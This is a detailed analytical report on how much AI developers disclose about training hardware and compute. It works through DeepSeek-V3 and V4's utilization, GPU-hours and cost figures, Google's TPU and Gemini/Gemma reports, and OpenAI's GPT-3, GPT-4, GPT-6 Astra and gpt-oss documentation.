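All six percentages describe the same GPUs doing the same work. Zhao and colleagues state that they use the BF16 peak for their MFU, but DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, which has twice the peak speed. Someone who knew only that V3 trained in FP8 at 39 percent MFU would naturally multiply by the FP8 peak and get 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the true amount.

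Neither peak fits V3 exactly, because DeepSeek kept attention, the routing of tokens to experts and a few other operations in formats more precise than FP8. If the extra 28 billion FLOP of attention ran at the BF16 peak and everything else at the FP8 peak, 385 TFLOP/s would be about 22 percent of the attainable speed. That is a fairer measure than 39 percent of how close V3 came to the chip's limits, though it makes the run look much less efficient.

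Using FP8 also created work that doesn't count toward MFU. Numbers in this format have few digits, and the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up their products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and moved partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this added no substantial overhead, but five months later Zhao and colleagues listed the movement of partial sums as a hardware limitation that reduces efficiency, and asked chipmakers to remove it.

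### Where the GPU-hours probably come from

The pretraining total appears to have been calculated from a rate rather than recorded as elapsed time. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours. At the steady speed given in the hardware paper, 272.8 billion tokens per day, the same training would take 54.25 days, within about 0.1 percent of the time implied by the table.

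A real run of this length would normally lose more time than that. At Llama 3's failure rate, 2,048 GPUs would have about 52 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. DeepSeek says training was remarkably stable, with no irrecoverable spikes in the loss (the model's prediction error) and no need to return to an earlier state because of a spike. This stability concerns the mathematics of training, so GPUs or cables could still have broken. DeepSeek gives no failure log or goodput figure to compare with Meta's.

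The omission probably makes little difference to the total. If each interruption stopped training for 17 minutes, the upper limit from Meta's figures, 52 of them would take about 15 hours, or 1 percent of the run. But Meta's GPU-hours seem to include downtime and DeepSeek's may not, so comparing the nearly equal averages of 341 and 343 TFLOP/s could slightly favor DeepSeek.

The published speed is ordinary for this hardware, and the token counts, step times and GPU-hours are consistent with each other. Nothing in these figures suggests that the final run needed more hardware than DeepSeek described. However, these checks can't prove that DeepSeek reported every hour. If the real total were twice as high, the average speed would be 171 TFLOP/s, which is slow but possible.

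### What the $5.576 million leaves out

The best-known figure in the report is also the least informative about what DeepSeek spent. It estimates the cost of renting the GPUs for the final run by multiplying the number of GPU-hours by an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek immediately adds that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect.) The calculation also omits salaries and the cost of data.

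In January 2025, many commentators nevertheless treated the figure as the full cost of developing the model. Some even applied it to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released that month. The exclusion is clear in the introduction, but the abstract gives only the GPU-hours for V3's "full training" and doesn't mention earlier experiments. Someone who read only the abstract could easily have thought that "full training" included them.

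DeepSeek's publications give enough detail to estimate some of what the figure omits. Before using FP8 for V3, DeepSeek compared it with BF16 by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. The larger one resembled DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, which has 21 billion active parameters. A run of that size takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so an FP8 run and a matching BF16 run would together need about 8 percent of V3's pretraining compute, or roughly 200,000 GPU-hours at V3's average speed. This comparison would have used more GPU time than V3's context extension and post-training combined, and it tested only one of several new techniques.

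In post-training, DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, a process called distillation, but the cost table has no separate line for training the teacher. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training are therefore a poor guide to how much compute it took to develop V3's reasoning ability. Llama 4's model card also has no separate figure for training its teacher model.

A rental price is also a poor guide to the cost of building a cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network costs $4,390 per GPU, so connecting 2,048 GPUs would cost about $9 million. That is more than the entire $5.576 million, and it doesn't include the GPUs. Renting the same GPUs for a full year at $2 per hour would cost about $36 million, whether or not DeepSeek was using them for a final run.

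If V3's final run made up the same share of R&D compute spending as Denain and Wu estimate for final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's total would be $25 million to $45 million. This range is only an illustration, because the shares cover all the final runs in a period and DeepSeek was working on other models too. A proper estimate would need the company's total number of GPUs and how long it used them, which the V3 publications don't report.

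The $5.576 million figure is credible as the cost of the final training run. It supports the claim that DeepSeek trained a strong model with a small final run, but it doesn't show that another company could develop one from scratch for the same amount.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models in April 2026, along with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Both are open-weight mixture-of-experts models that can handle passages of a million tokens. V4-Pro needed about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, but the hardware details in the V3 publications have no equivalent for either V4 model:

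| | V3 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Training chips | 2,048 H800s | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Interconnect | NVLink and InfiniBand | not disclosed | not disclosed |
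| MFU | 39% of BF16 peak | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Cost | $5.576 million, as rental | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The efficiency figures that DeepSeek emphasizes for V4 are about running the finished model, so they don't help estimate how much hardware DeepSeek used to train it. For example, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per generated token as the earlier V3.2.

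DeepSeek still gives the layer sizes, learning rates and batch sizes for V4, which reach 94.4 million tokens for V4-Pro. It also reports that, unlike V3, the V4 models had spikes in their loss during training, which came back even after DeepSeek returned to an earlier state. DeepSeek's remedy was to choose each token's experts using a slightly older version of the model. This made training about 20 percent slower while it was active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a spike. DeepSeek says the overall slowdown was negligible, but it doesn't give a total training time, so outsiders can't calculate the slowdown in hours.

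The compute estimates for V4 are also less complete than the one for V3. Attention added about 13 percent to V3's compute with passages of 4,096 tokens. V4's training started at about the same length but increased to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million tokens, and switched along the way to a form of attention that processes only selected parts of the text. DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens it used at each length, so we can't reliably add the missing compute.

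The amount of compute used for V4's post-training is even more uncertain. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for each. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model. Post-training took 0.2 percent of the reported GPU-hours for V3, whereas reinforcement learning for Beam took more than twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining. DeepSeek has not disclosed enough to tell whether V4 falls between these two cases, or where.

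The compute doesn't determine the size of the cluster either. At V3's average speed, pretraining both V4 models would take about 9.9 million H800 hours, or 201 days on V3's 2,048 GPUs, which would fit into the 16 months between the two releases. DeepSeek may well have used a much larger cluster or newer chips, but the model figures alone don't require either.

### Which chips trained V4?

*DeepSeek-V4* doesn't disclose which chips were used to train V4, so it leaves open whether a Chinese developer can train a leading model without Nvidia. DeepSeek does report testing one piece of software on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs (neural processing units). The software overlaps communication and computation in the expert layers. It ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a conventional version when the model was generating ordinary answers, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases where delays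 matter most.

Those tests show that DeepSeek wanted V4 to run on Huawei hardware and had made part of it work there. But they covered only one component, and the speedups are for using a model, including to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips.

Other passages suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia GPUs. DeepSeek released the version of the software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and it checks new code against hand-written CUDA programs. To make training exactly repeatable, it gave each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's term for a GPU's processing unit) its own storage for intermediate sums in the backward pass, which happens only in training. DeepSeek also refers to "our GPU cluster" when describing post-training, whereas elsewhere it calls Huawei's chips NPUs. It built V4's training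 software on the system it had developed for V3, which ran on H800s.

Together, these details make it likely that DeepSeek used Nvidia GPUs for at least part of the training, but they are clues from vocabulary and software rather than a disclosure. They don't identify a GPU model, and DeepSeek could have used different chips for different stages of training.

V4's cluster may also have had faster links than V3's. DeepSeek dropped V3's rule that a token's experts could be on at most four servers, which was meant to reduce InfiniBand traffic. It also calculates that each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can hide the communication for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing in V4-Pro's expert layers. A 50-gigabyte-per-second link like those in V3's cluster would therefore be enough for only about 307 TFLOP/s, far below an H800's FP8 peak of nearly 2,000. But DeepSeek also redesigned how it divided the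 work among chips, and some of the traffic would stay on faster links within a server, so dropping the rule doesn't prove that the network was faster.

*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) provides more direct evidence about Huawei's chips, though not about DeepSeek's use of them. It describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained both V4 models on Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all of the parameters, so the chips had to perform the same forward and backward passes as in pretraining. V4-Pro reached an MFU of 11.67 percent with an existing open-source recipe, and the team raised this to 34.22 percent by changing how it divided the work, moved data and ran individual operations.

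The bottlenecks differed from those DeepSeek faced with V3. The team measured communication at 52.2 percent of the chips' recorded working time, but traffic to and from the experts made up only about a seventh of that communication time. The team credits the fast links in Huawei's system for this small share. Combining partial results and passing data between pipeline stages took far more of the communication time. V4's new attention method also suited the chips poorly, because they spent much of its running time moving data instead of calculating.

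*SLAI T-Rex* therefore shows that Ascend chips can train V4-Pro at a respectable speed, at least after a lot of specialized work. But the institute started from models that DeepSeek had already trained, and it adapted them to one field, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Its fine-tuning set had 10,000 examples, which made this a much easier test of reliability than pretraining on 33 trillion tokens. The low starting speed suggests that if DeepSeek did pretrain V4 on Ascend chips, it either had much better software than the public recipe or accepted a very inefficient run.

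## What do Google's Gemini documents say about training hardware?

Google trains its models on chips it designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In 2022 it reported how many TPUs it had used for its largest language model and how efficiently they ran. The next flagship models for which it described the hardware in detail were Gemini 1.0 and 2.5. It named the chip and described the engineering for both, but didn't say how many chips it had used. For Gemini 3 Pro, it disclosed only that it had used TPUs.

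The 2022 model was PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters that Google trained on 780 billion tokens. Google's PaLM paper gives 6,144 TPU v4 chips and an MFU of 46.2 percent. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, a paper by Google engineers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), gives a BF16 peak of 275 TFLOP/s for each chip, so PaLM's chips averaged about 127 TFLOP/s. The model's size and data imply about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which the cluster could finish in about 37 days without interruptions. None of the Gemini reports gives enough figures to repeat this calculation.

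### Gemini 1.0: the size of a pod, but not the number of pods

Google trained the Gemini 1.0 models on TPU v4 and TPU v5e chips, depending on the model. It trained Ultra, the largest model, on TPU v4s in several data centers. These chips are grouped into pods of 4,096, and the dedicated network within each pod is much faster than the one between pods.

A pod consists of 64-chip cubes (4 × 4 × 4) connected by optical switches, which can rearrange the cubes in about 10 seconds. Google kept a few cubes in each pod in reserve so it could swap one in after a failure or do maintenance without stopping the run. It split the model among the chips within a pod and used data parallelism between pods, matching the work to the speed of the links, as Meta did with Llama 3.

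The *Gemini* report gives a goodput of 97 percent for the largest job, up from 85 percent in what appear to be the PaLM or PaLM 2 runs. Google credits the rise to a change in how it recovered from failures. It kept extra copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, so a restarted group of chips could load the state directly from an intact copy instead of from storage.

The report doesn't give the number of pods, the MFU, the number of training tokens or the training duration, though it notes that pretraining the mid-sized Pro model took weeks and used a fraction of Ultra's resources. It gives parameter counts only for the two small Nano models (1.8 and 3.25 billion). Ultra used more than one pod, so its cluster had at least about 8,000 chips (8,192 minus the spare cubes). Outsiders have had to estimate Ultra's training compute from other evidence.

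### Gemini 2.5: at least 17,920 chips

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers several models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google trained this family on a newer chip, the TPU v5p, using "multiple 8960-chip pods" in several data centers. "Multiple" means at least two, so the job had at least 17,920 chips if Google used the pods in full, but the phrase sets no upper limit.

The lower bound is not very informative because each TPU v5p has a BF16 peak of 459 TFLOP/s, less than half that of an H100. Two full pods have a combined peak of about 8.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly half that of the 16,384 GPUs Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier.

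The failure rate hints at a larger cluster. Google reports hardware interruptions "multiple times per hour". Two pods have 4,480 servers with four chips each. If those servers failed as often as Meta's did during Llama 3's training, the job would have stopped about once every 85 minutes. At that failure rate, a cluster would need nearly six pods to have two interruptions an hour. But Google's servers may fail more often than Meta's, or the two companies may count failures differently, so this comparison can't give a reliable estimate of the cluster's size.

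### Training on after a failure

With interruptions that frequent, the cost of each one matters a great deal. Before Gemini 2.5, a failed machine could stop the whole job for ten minutes or more while the system waited for healthy replacements. Google's solution, which it calls slice-granularity elasticity, works as follows:

1. The system divides the job's chips into groups called slices.
2. When a machine fails, the controlling program drops the slice that contains it.
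3. The program reconfigures the remaining slices to continue without it, which costs tens of seconds of training.
4. The job runs at about 97 percent of its normal throughput until the missing slice recovers.

Google can drop a slice because other chips hold complete copies of the model. Meta's 2026 method for 98,304 GPUs uses the same idea, but Google used its version to train a released family of models.

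Google's figures for this are consistent with each other. The TPUs were computing for 93.4 percent of the run. About half of the remaining 6.6 percent went to these reconfigurations, and the other half to rare cases in which the method failed. The reconfigurations therefore took about two minutes in every hour, enough for four interruptions of 30 seconds each, whereas four ten-minute waits would have taken 40 minutes.

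The 97 percent figure would also be consistent with one slice being about a thirty-third of the job. Google doesn't give the number of chips in a slice, so outsiders can't use that fraction to estimate the size of the whole cluster.

### Catching silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running but occasionally calculate a wrong number without reporting an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. It is particularly harmful in data-parallel training, where one wrong number can reach every chip in the job through the shared gradients. Google expected such events to affect Gemini 1.0's training every week or two.

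On earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat every step that might have been affected. For Gemini 2.5, the training software monitored measurements from each step and immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. The software was deterministic, so working hardware always gave exactly the same result for the same inputs. A different result on the repeat therefore pointed to a hardware fault rather than odd training data. Each chip also produced checksums (short numerical summaries) of its intermediate results, and comparing these showed which chip was at fault. Google could usually identify a faulty chip within a few minutes and remove it from the job.

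About 0.25 percent of steps looked suspicious enough to repeat, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. The other repeats were false alarms, but they took little time compared with hours of searching. Google's method can only find corruption that disturbs the measurements, so an error too small to look suspicious would remain in the model.

### Is 93 percent comparable with 97 percent?

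Jouppi and colleagues put Gemini 2.5's goodput at 93 percent and describe Gemini 1.0's 97 percent as a similar measure, but the two differ slightly. The 97 percent counts only useful new steps, while the 93.4 percent in *Gemini 2.5* covers all the time the chips spent computing. That time includes the roughly 4.5 percent of computed steps that were repeats or were discarded when Google returned to an earlier state to debug the model.

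Leaving those out gives 0.934 × 0.955, or about 89 percent, so by the older definition the share of time lost rose from about 3 percent to about 11 percent. This doesn't make the newer system worse, because it withstood several failures an hour and part of the loss came from problems with the model rather than the hardware.

Google doesn't publish enough detail to estimate Gemini 2.5's training compute from either the hardware or the model. It omits the number of chips, the training duration and the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) needed for a hardware-based estimate. It also omits the number of training tokens and active parameters needed to estimate compute from the model, which is a mixture-of-experts. Google reports that it increased the compute for reinforcement learning, but not by how much. It doesn't specify which Gemini 2.5 model the failure statistics describe, although the scale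 suggests the largest.

### Gemini 3: one sentence about the hardware

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also publishes a short model card for each release. In June 2025, the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to the technical report for more detail. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, refers readers to a separate report only for safety testing.

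The introduction to the Gemini 3 Pro card says that the card contains more information than earlier ones about training data, distribution and intended uses, but it doesn't list hardware among these areas. Only one sentence in the hardware entry is about this model, and it says that Google trained it on TPUs. The rest says that TPUs in general handle large computations, often have a lot of memory, and are useful in pods for large models. The entry doesn't even give the TPU generation, so the chip could have a BF16 peak of 459 TFLOP/s or be five times as fast.

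The same sentences appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which predates Gemini 3, and in its 2026 *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. The Gemini 3 Pro card, however, no longer pointed to a fuller account.

Many later cards don't contain the paragraph at all and refer to an earlier card instead. A reader who wants to know what hardware trained Gemini 3.7 Flash has to open four documents:

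| Model card | Published | Hardware entry |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) | August 2026 | See the Gemini 3.6 Flash card |
| *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) | July 2026 | See the Gemini 3.5 Flash card |
| *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) | May 2026 | See the Gemini 3 Flash card |
| *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) | December 2025 | TPUs, followed by the general description |

The answer at the end of the chain is also incomplete, because it comes from the Gemini 3 Flash card, published in December 2025. Google gives Gemini 3.6 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so some of that model's training must have happened after the card came out. Google may well have used TPUs again, but no card in the chain covers that later training.

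Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for hardware. All of this concerns the Gemini 3 series. Gemini 4 Argon has its own card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on October 13, 2026.

### Gemma: chip counts for the smaller models

Google is more open about Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models. It reported in 2024 that it had trained the first 7-billion-parameter Gemma on 4,096 TPU v5e chips and 6 trillion tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, gives a chip type and an exact count for all five models in the current generation:

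| Model | Parameters | Chip | Number of chips | Layout (groups × chips per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion effective | TPU v6e | 4,096 | 32 × 128 |
| E4B | 4.5 billion effective | TPU v6e | 6,144 | 24 × 256 |
| 12B | 12 billion | TPU v5p | 12,288 | 48 × 256 |
| 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 3.8 billion active | TPU v6e | 6,144 | 24 × 256 |
| 31B | 31 billion | TPU v6e | 10,240 | 40 × 256 |

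"Effective" leaves out some large lookup tables that add little computation. The last column comes from the report's figures for how Google divided the work, and its numbers in every row multiply to the stated number of chips.

The lower bound of two pods for Gemini 2.5 looks very low compared with the figures for Gemma. Google trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, on 12,288 TPU v5p chips, more than one full pod. Two pods of the same chip would be less than one and a half times as many. Google could have trained its flagship on so few, since a company can train a small model on many chips for a short time, but it seems unlikely.

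The table also shows that a chip count reveals little about training compute without a duration. The 12-billion-parameter model had the most chips, although the 31-billion-parameter model needs about two and a half times as much computation per token. The report's sections on pretraining and infrastructure give no duration, MFU or number of tokens. Outsiders therefore can't estimate training compute for Gemma 4, as they can for the first 7-billion-parameter Gemma, even though Gemma 4's hardware table is more complete than anything Google has published about Gemini.

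Gemma 4's larger models used the elasticity method from Gemini 2.5. Google now reports a delay of a few seconds per interruption, down from tens of seconds, but doesn't give the number of interruptions or the overall goodput.

### The 2026 paper on Google's training machines

Google also publishes a lot about the TPU itself. Jouppi and colleagues cover the machines in much more detail than any Gemini report. These are the three most recent generations in their paper:

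| | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| BF16 peak per chip | 275 TFLOP/s | 459 TFLOP/s | 2,307 TFLOP/s |
| 8-bit peak per chip | none | 459 TFLOP/s | 4,614 TFLOP/s |
| Memory per chip | 32 GiB | 96 GiB | 192 GiB |
| Chips per pod | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Links per chip | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed of each link, each way | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

As the 8-bit row shows, the TPU v5p is no faster in 8-bit formats than in BF16, so the same peak throughput applies to Gemini 2.5 whichever format was used in training. For a model trained on Ironwood, the peak would depend on the format.

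Each chip's six links connect it to its neighbors in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite sides are joined. Data for a distant chip has to pass through others on the way, but this fast network extends across the whole pod. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, by contrast, the fastest links connected only the eight GPUs in a server.

A fixed grid of this size would rarely be in full working order. If each of an Ironwood pod's 2,304 servers worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only about 10 percent of the time (0.999^2304). The optical switches avoid this problem by forming the grid from whichever cubes are working. A pod has 144 cubes, and Google often runs jobs of about 2,000 chips, which take 32 cubes each. A pod can fit four such jobs and have 16 cubes left over.

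Ironwood also moves part of the search for silent data corruption into the chip. A built-in circuit tests the matrix multiplication unit before the chip enters service and while it is in use. For the unit that handles most other arithmetic, the chip repeats randomly chosen operations on different circuits while those circuits are idle. A mismatch reveals a fault, and the check doesn't slow training. Google reports that this has found defective chips that every other test missed. Unlike the method for Gemini 2.5, it can detect errors too small to disturb the training measurements. But it checks only a sample of operations, so it is better at finding a chip that fails repeatedly than at catching any single error.

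The paper even offers a way to convert emissions into compute. It estimates that a TPU v5p causes 265 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10^18 FLOP, including the chip's manufacture. If Google published the emissions from training a model on these chips, dividing by this figure would give a rough total for its compute. The Gemini 3 Pro card gives no emissions figure, only a statement that TPUs fit Google's commitment to operate sustainably. (The paper's own example, for the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, contains a mistake. The result is 83 million grams, or 83 metric tons, but the paper gives 83 million metric tons.)

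The paper links only two Google models, Gemini 1.0 and 2.5, to a particular TPU, and for Gemini 2.5 it repeats the phrase about multiple pods without giving a number. It doesn't name any model that Google trained on Ironwood. Its list of five generations omits the TPU v6 because Jouppi and colleagues consider it a chip for running finished models, yet Google trained four of the five Gemma 4 models on it.

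## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclose?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish little about the clusters that train their models. In 2020, OpenAI gave enough detail for outsiders to calculate GPT-3's training compute, but it withheld all the figures they would need to do the same for GPT-4. Since then, hardware details for OpenAI's and xAI's flagship models have come mostly from executives' remarks, the chip supplier and posts about data centers. The main exception is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI.

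### GPT-3: the compute without the cluster

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, on Nvidia V100 GPUs in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. OpenAI divided the model among the GPUs using both tensor and pipeline parallelism, and chose the exact layer sizes partly to spread the work evenly.

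OpenAI's description of GPT-3's training gives neither the number of GPUs nor how long training took. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists the hardware behind notable language models. Its table gives the chip type for GPT-3 but leaves the chip count blank, though it includes chip counts for two Google models, PaLM and Gopher.

Training compute can still be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", also charts the compute for each of its models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 therefore took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. That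 could mean 36 days at 100 petaflop/s or a year at 10, so the total doesn't reveal the size of the machine.

The paper also covers some of the compute outside the final run. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Together they have about 25 billion parameters, so training them added about 14 percent to the compute for the largest model. When the team found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, it decided that retraining would cost too much.

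### GPT-4: ratios without totals

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method. OpenAI cites competition and safety as its reasons. Without these details, readers cannot calculate the training compute from either the hardware or the model.

OpenAI also wrote that it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. It didn't give a date, name the third parties or commit anyone to publishing the advice, so the report gives outsiders no way to check whether OpenAI followed through.

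The report does explain how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller runs. The team trained small models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and predicted its final loss very accurately.

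OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, using models with at most one-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each group before training ended. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

OpenAI's charts show compute only in relative terms, with GPT-4's total set to 1 and the small models at fractions of it. If OpenAI had published the FLOP for any one of the small models, readers could have calculated GPT-4's total by dividing that figure by the model's fraction. The prediction runs used little compute compared with GPT-4, since even ten runs at the upper limit would add only 1 percent to its total. The ratios don't cover failed attempts or other research.

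The list of contributors gives some idea of the engineering behind the run. For pretraining, it names ten people under "compute cluster scaling", eight under "hardware correctness", and one lead each for supercomputing, throughput, and uptime and stability. Meta described the same subjects in detail for Llama 3. OpenAI presumably had comparable measurements of speed and failures, but the report contains none.

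### GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra: details from outside the system card

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, describes the documentation after GPT-4 as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. The available hardware details are similarly scattered.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI GPUs Used To Train OpenAI's GPT-5.2* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to train and deploy GPT-5.2. These two generations of chips have very different peak speeds, and the article doesn't specify how OpenAI divided the training between them.

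OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.5. In a post about its data centers, it named Abilene, Texas, as the training site. The site is part of OpenAI's Stargate data center program, operates on Oracle's cloud and runs Nvidia GB200 systems. OpenAI therefore very probably trained the model on GB200s, but it doesn't say in this passage how many GPUs it used.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long and does not mention hardware. The main text of the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, covers test results, prices and safeguards at length but gives no GPU count or training site.

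OpenAI told journalists the size and location of the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra. The company described the training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

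Nvidia, the supplier, disclosed the chip type. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in NVLink72 racks and that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", as The Next Web (2026) reported. Press reports can distort such figures. PC Gamer's headline gives 100,000 GPUs, but its text turns Huang's figure into more than 100,000 server racks, which would hold over 7 million GPUs at 72 per rack.

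None of these public remarks gives the training duration, number format or MFU, so a count of 100,000 GPUs is consistent with a wide range of training compute. Reflection uses a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the closely related GB300. At that peak and an assumed MFU of 40 percent, 100,000 GPUs would perform about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP per day, matching the training compute of Llama 3's largest model in about five days. One month of training would give 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and four months would give 9.3 × 10^26. Training in FP8, which has a higher peak, would double both totals at the same MFU.

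It is also unclear whether the 100,000 GPUs were used for pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Beam used more GPUs for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. OpenAI told reporters that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and the count may or may not include the GPUs that ran those models.

The run also doesn't show how much hardware OpenAI had at the site. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the computing capacity of about 1.02 million H100s. That capacity equals roughly 400,000 to 450,000 GB200 GPUs by peak speed, so a run on 100,000 would have used about a quarter of the site. This range is close to the 400,000 GPUs in Huang's post, although he may have meant a different set of machines.

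The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and OpenAI's summary for Astra reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This is the top of three ranges on the form, and the range below it runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would also fall into the top range.

The range describes the size of the dataset, which can differ from the number of tokens the model processed. GPT-3's datasets held about 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion, drawing on some sources more than three times and using only part of others. The form also lets developers leave out datasets that keep changing. Even with an exact token count, calculating Astra's compute would require the number of active parameters.

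### gpt-oss: GPU-hours for an open-weight model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these open-weight models took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, and the smaller one almost ten times fewer, but its training section omits the size of the cluster. The training section of Astra's card doesn't give GPU-hours. The larger gpt-oss model's 2.1 million GPU-hours would take about 43 days on 2,048 GPUs, the number DeepSeek used for V3, or a little over five days on 16,384, the most Meta used for Llama 3.

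The card also gives the parameter counts, which anyone could find by examining the downloaded weights. Both models use a mixture of experts. The larger has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller has 21 billion, 3.6 billion of them active. The card gives the size of the training data only as "trillions of tokens".

The GPU-hours are surprisingly high for so few active parameters. The larger model took 79 percent as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, although each token needs only about a seventh as much arithmetic as in V3. The table below shows how many tokens OpenAI could have processed in the reported hours at two average speeds. The first speed, 341 TFLOP/s per GPU, is the average for Llama 3's largest model.

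| Model | Active parameters | H100 hours | Tokens at 341 TFLOP/s (calculated) | Tokens at 100 TFLOP/s (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 2.1 million | 84 trillion | 25 trillion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | about 0.21 million | 12 trillion | 3.5 trillion |

Twelve trillion tokens would be ordinary for the smaller model, but 84 trillion for the larger one would be more than twice what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. The difference between the two models is also odd, because the larger one needs only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. If both trained at the same speed, a tenfold difference in GPU-hours would mean the larger model trained on about seven times as many tokens.

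OpenAI may have trained the larger model on more data, but that model's training was probably also less efficient. Its layers have 128 experts each, compared with 32 in the smaller model, which tends to increase communication and leave each expert with less work. Reinforcement learning could also account for some of the hours. OpenAI reports the figure in the section on pretraining but describes it as the total for "the training run", and both models later went through reinforcement learning with methods similar to those used for its o3 reasoning model. Training on long passages would also add computation for attention.

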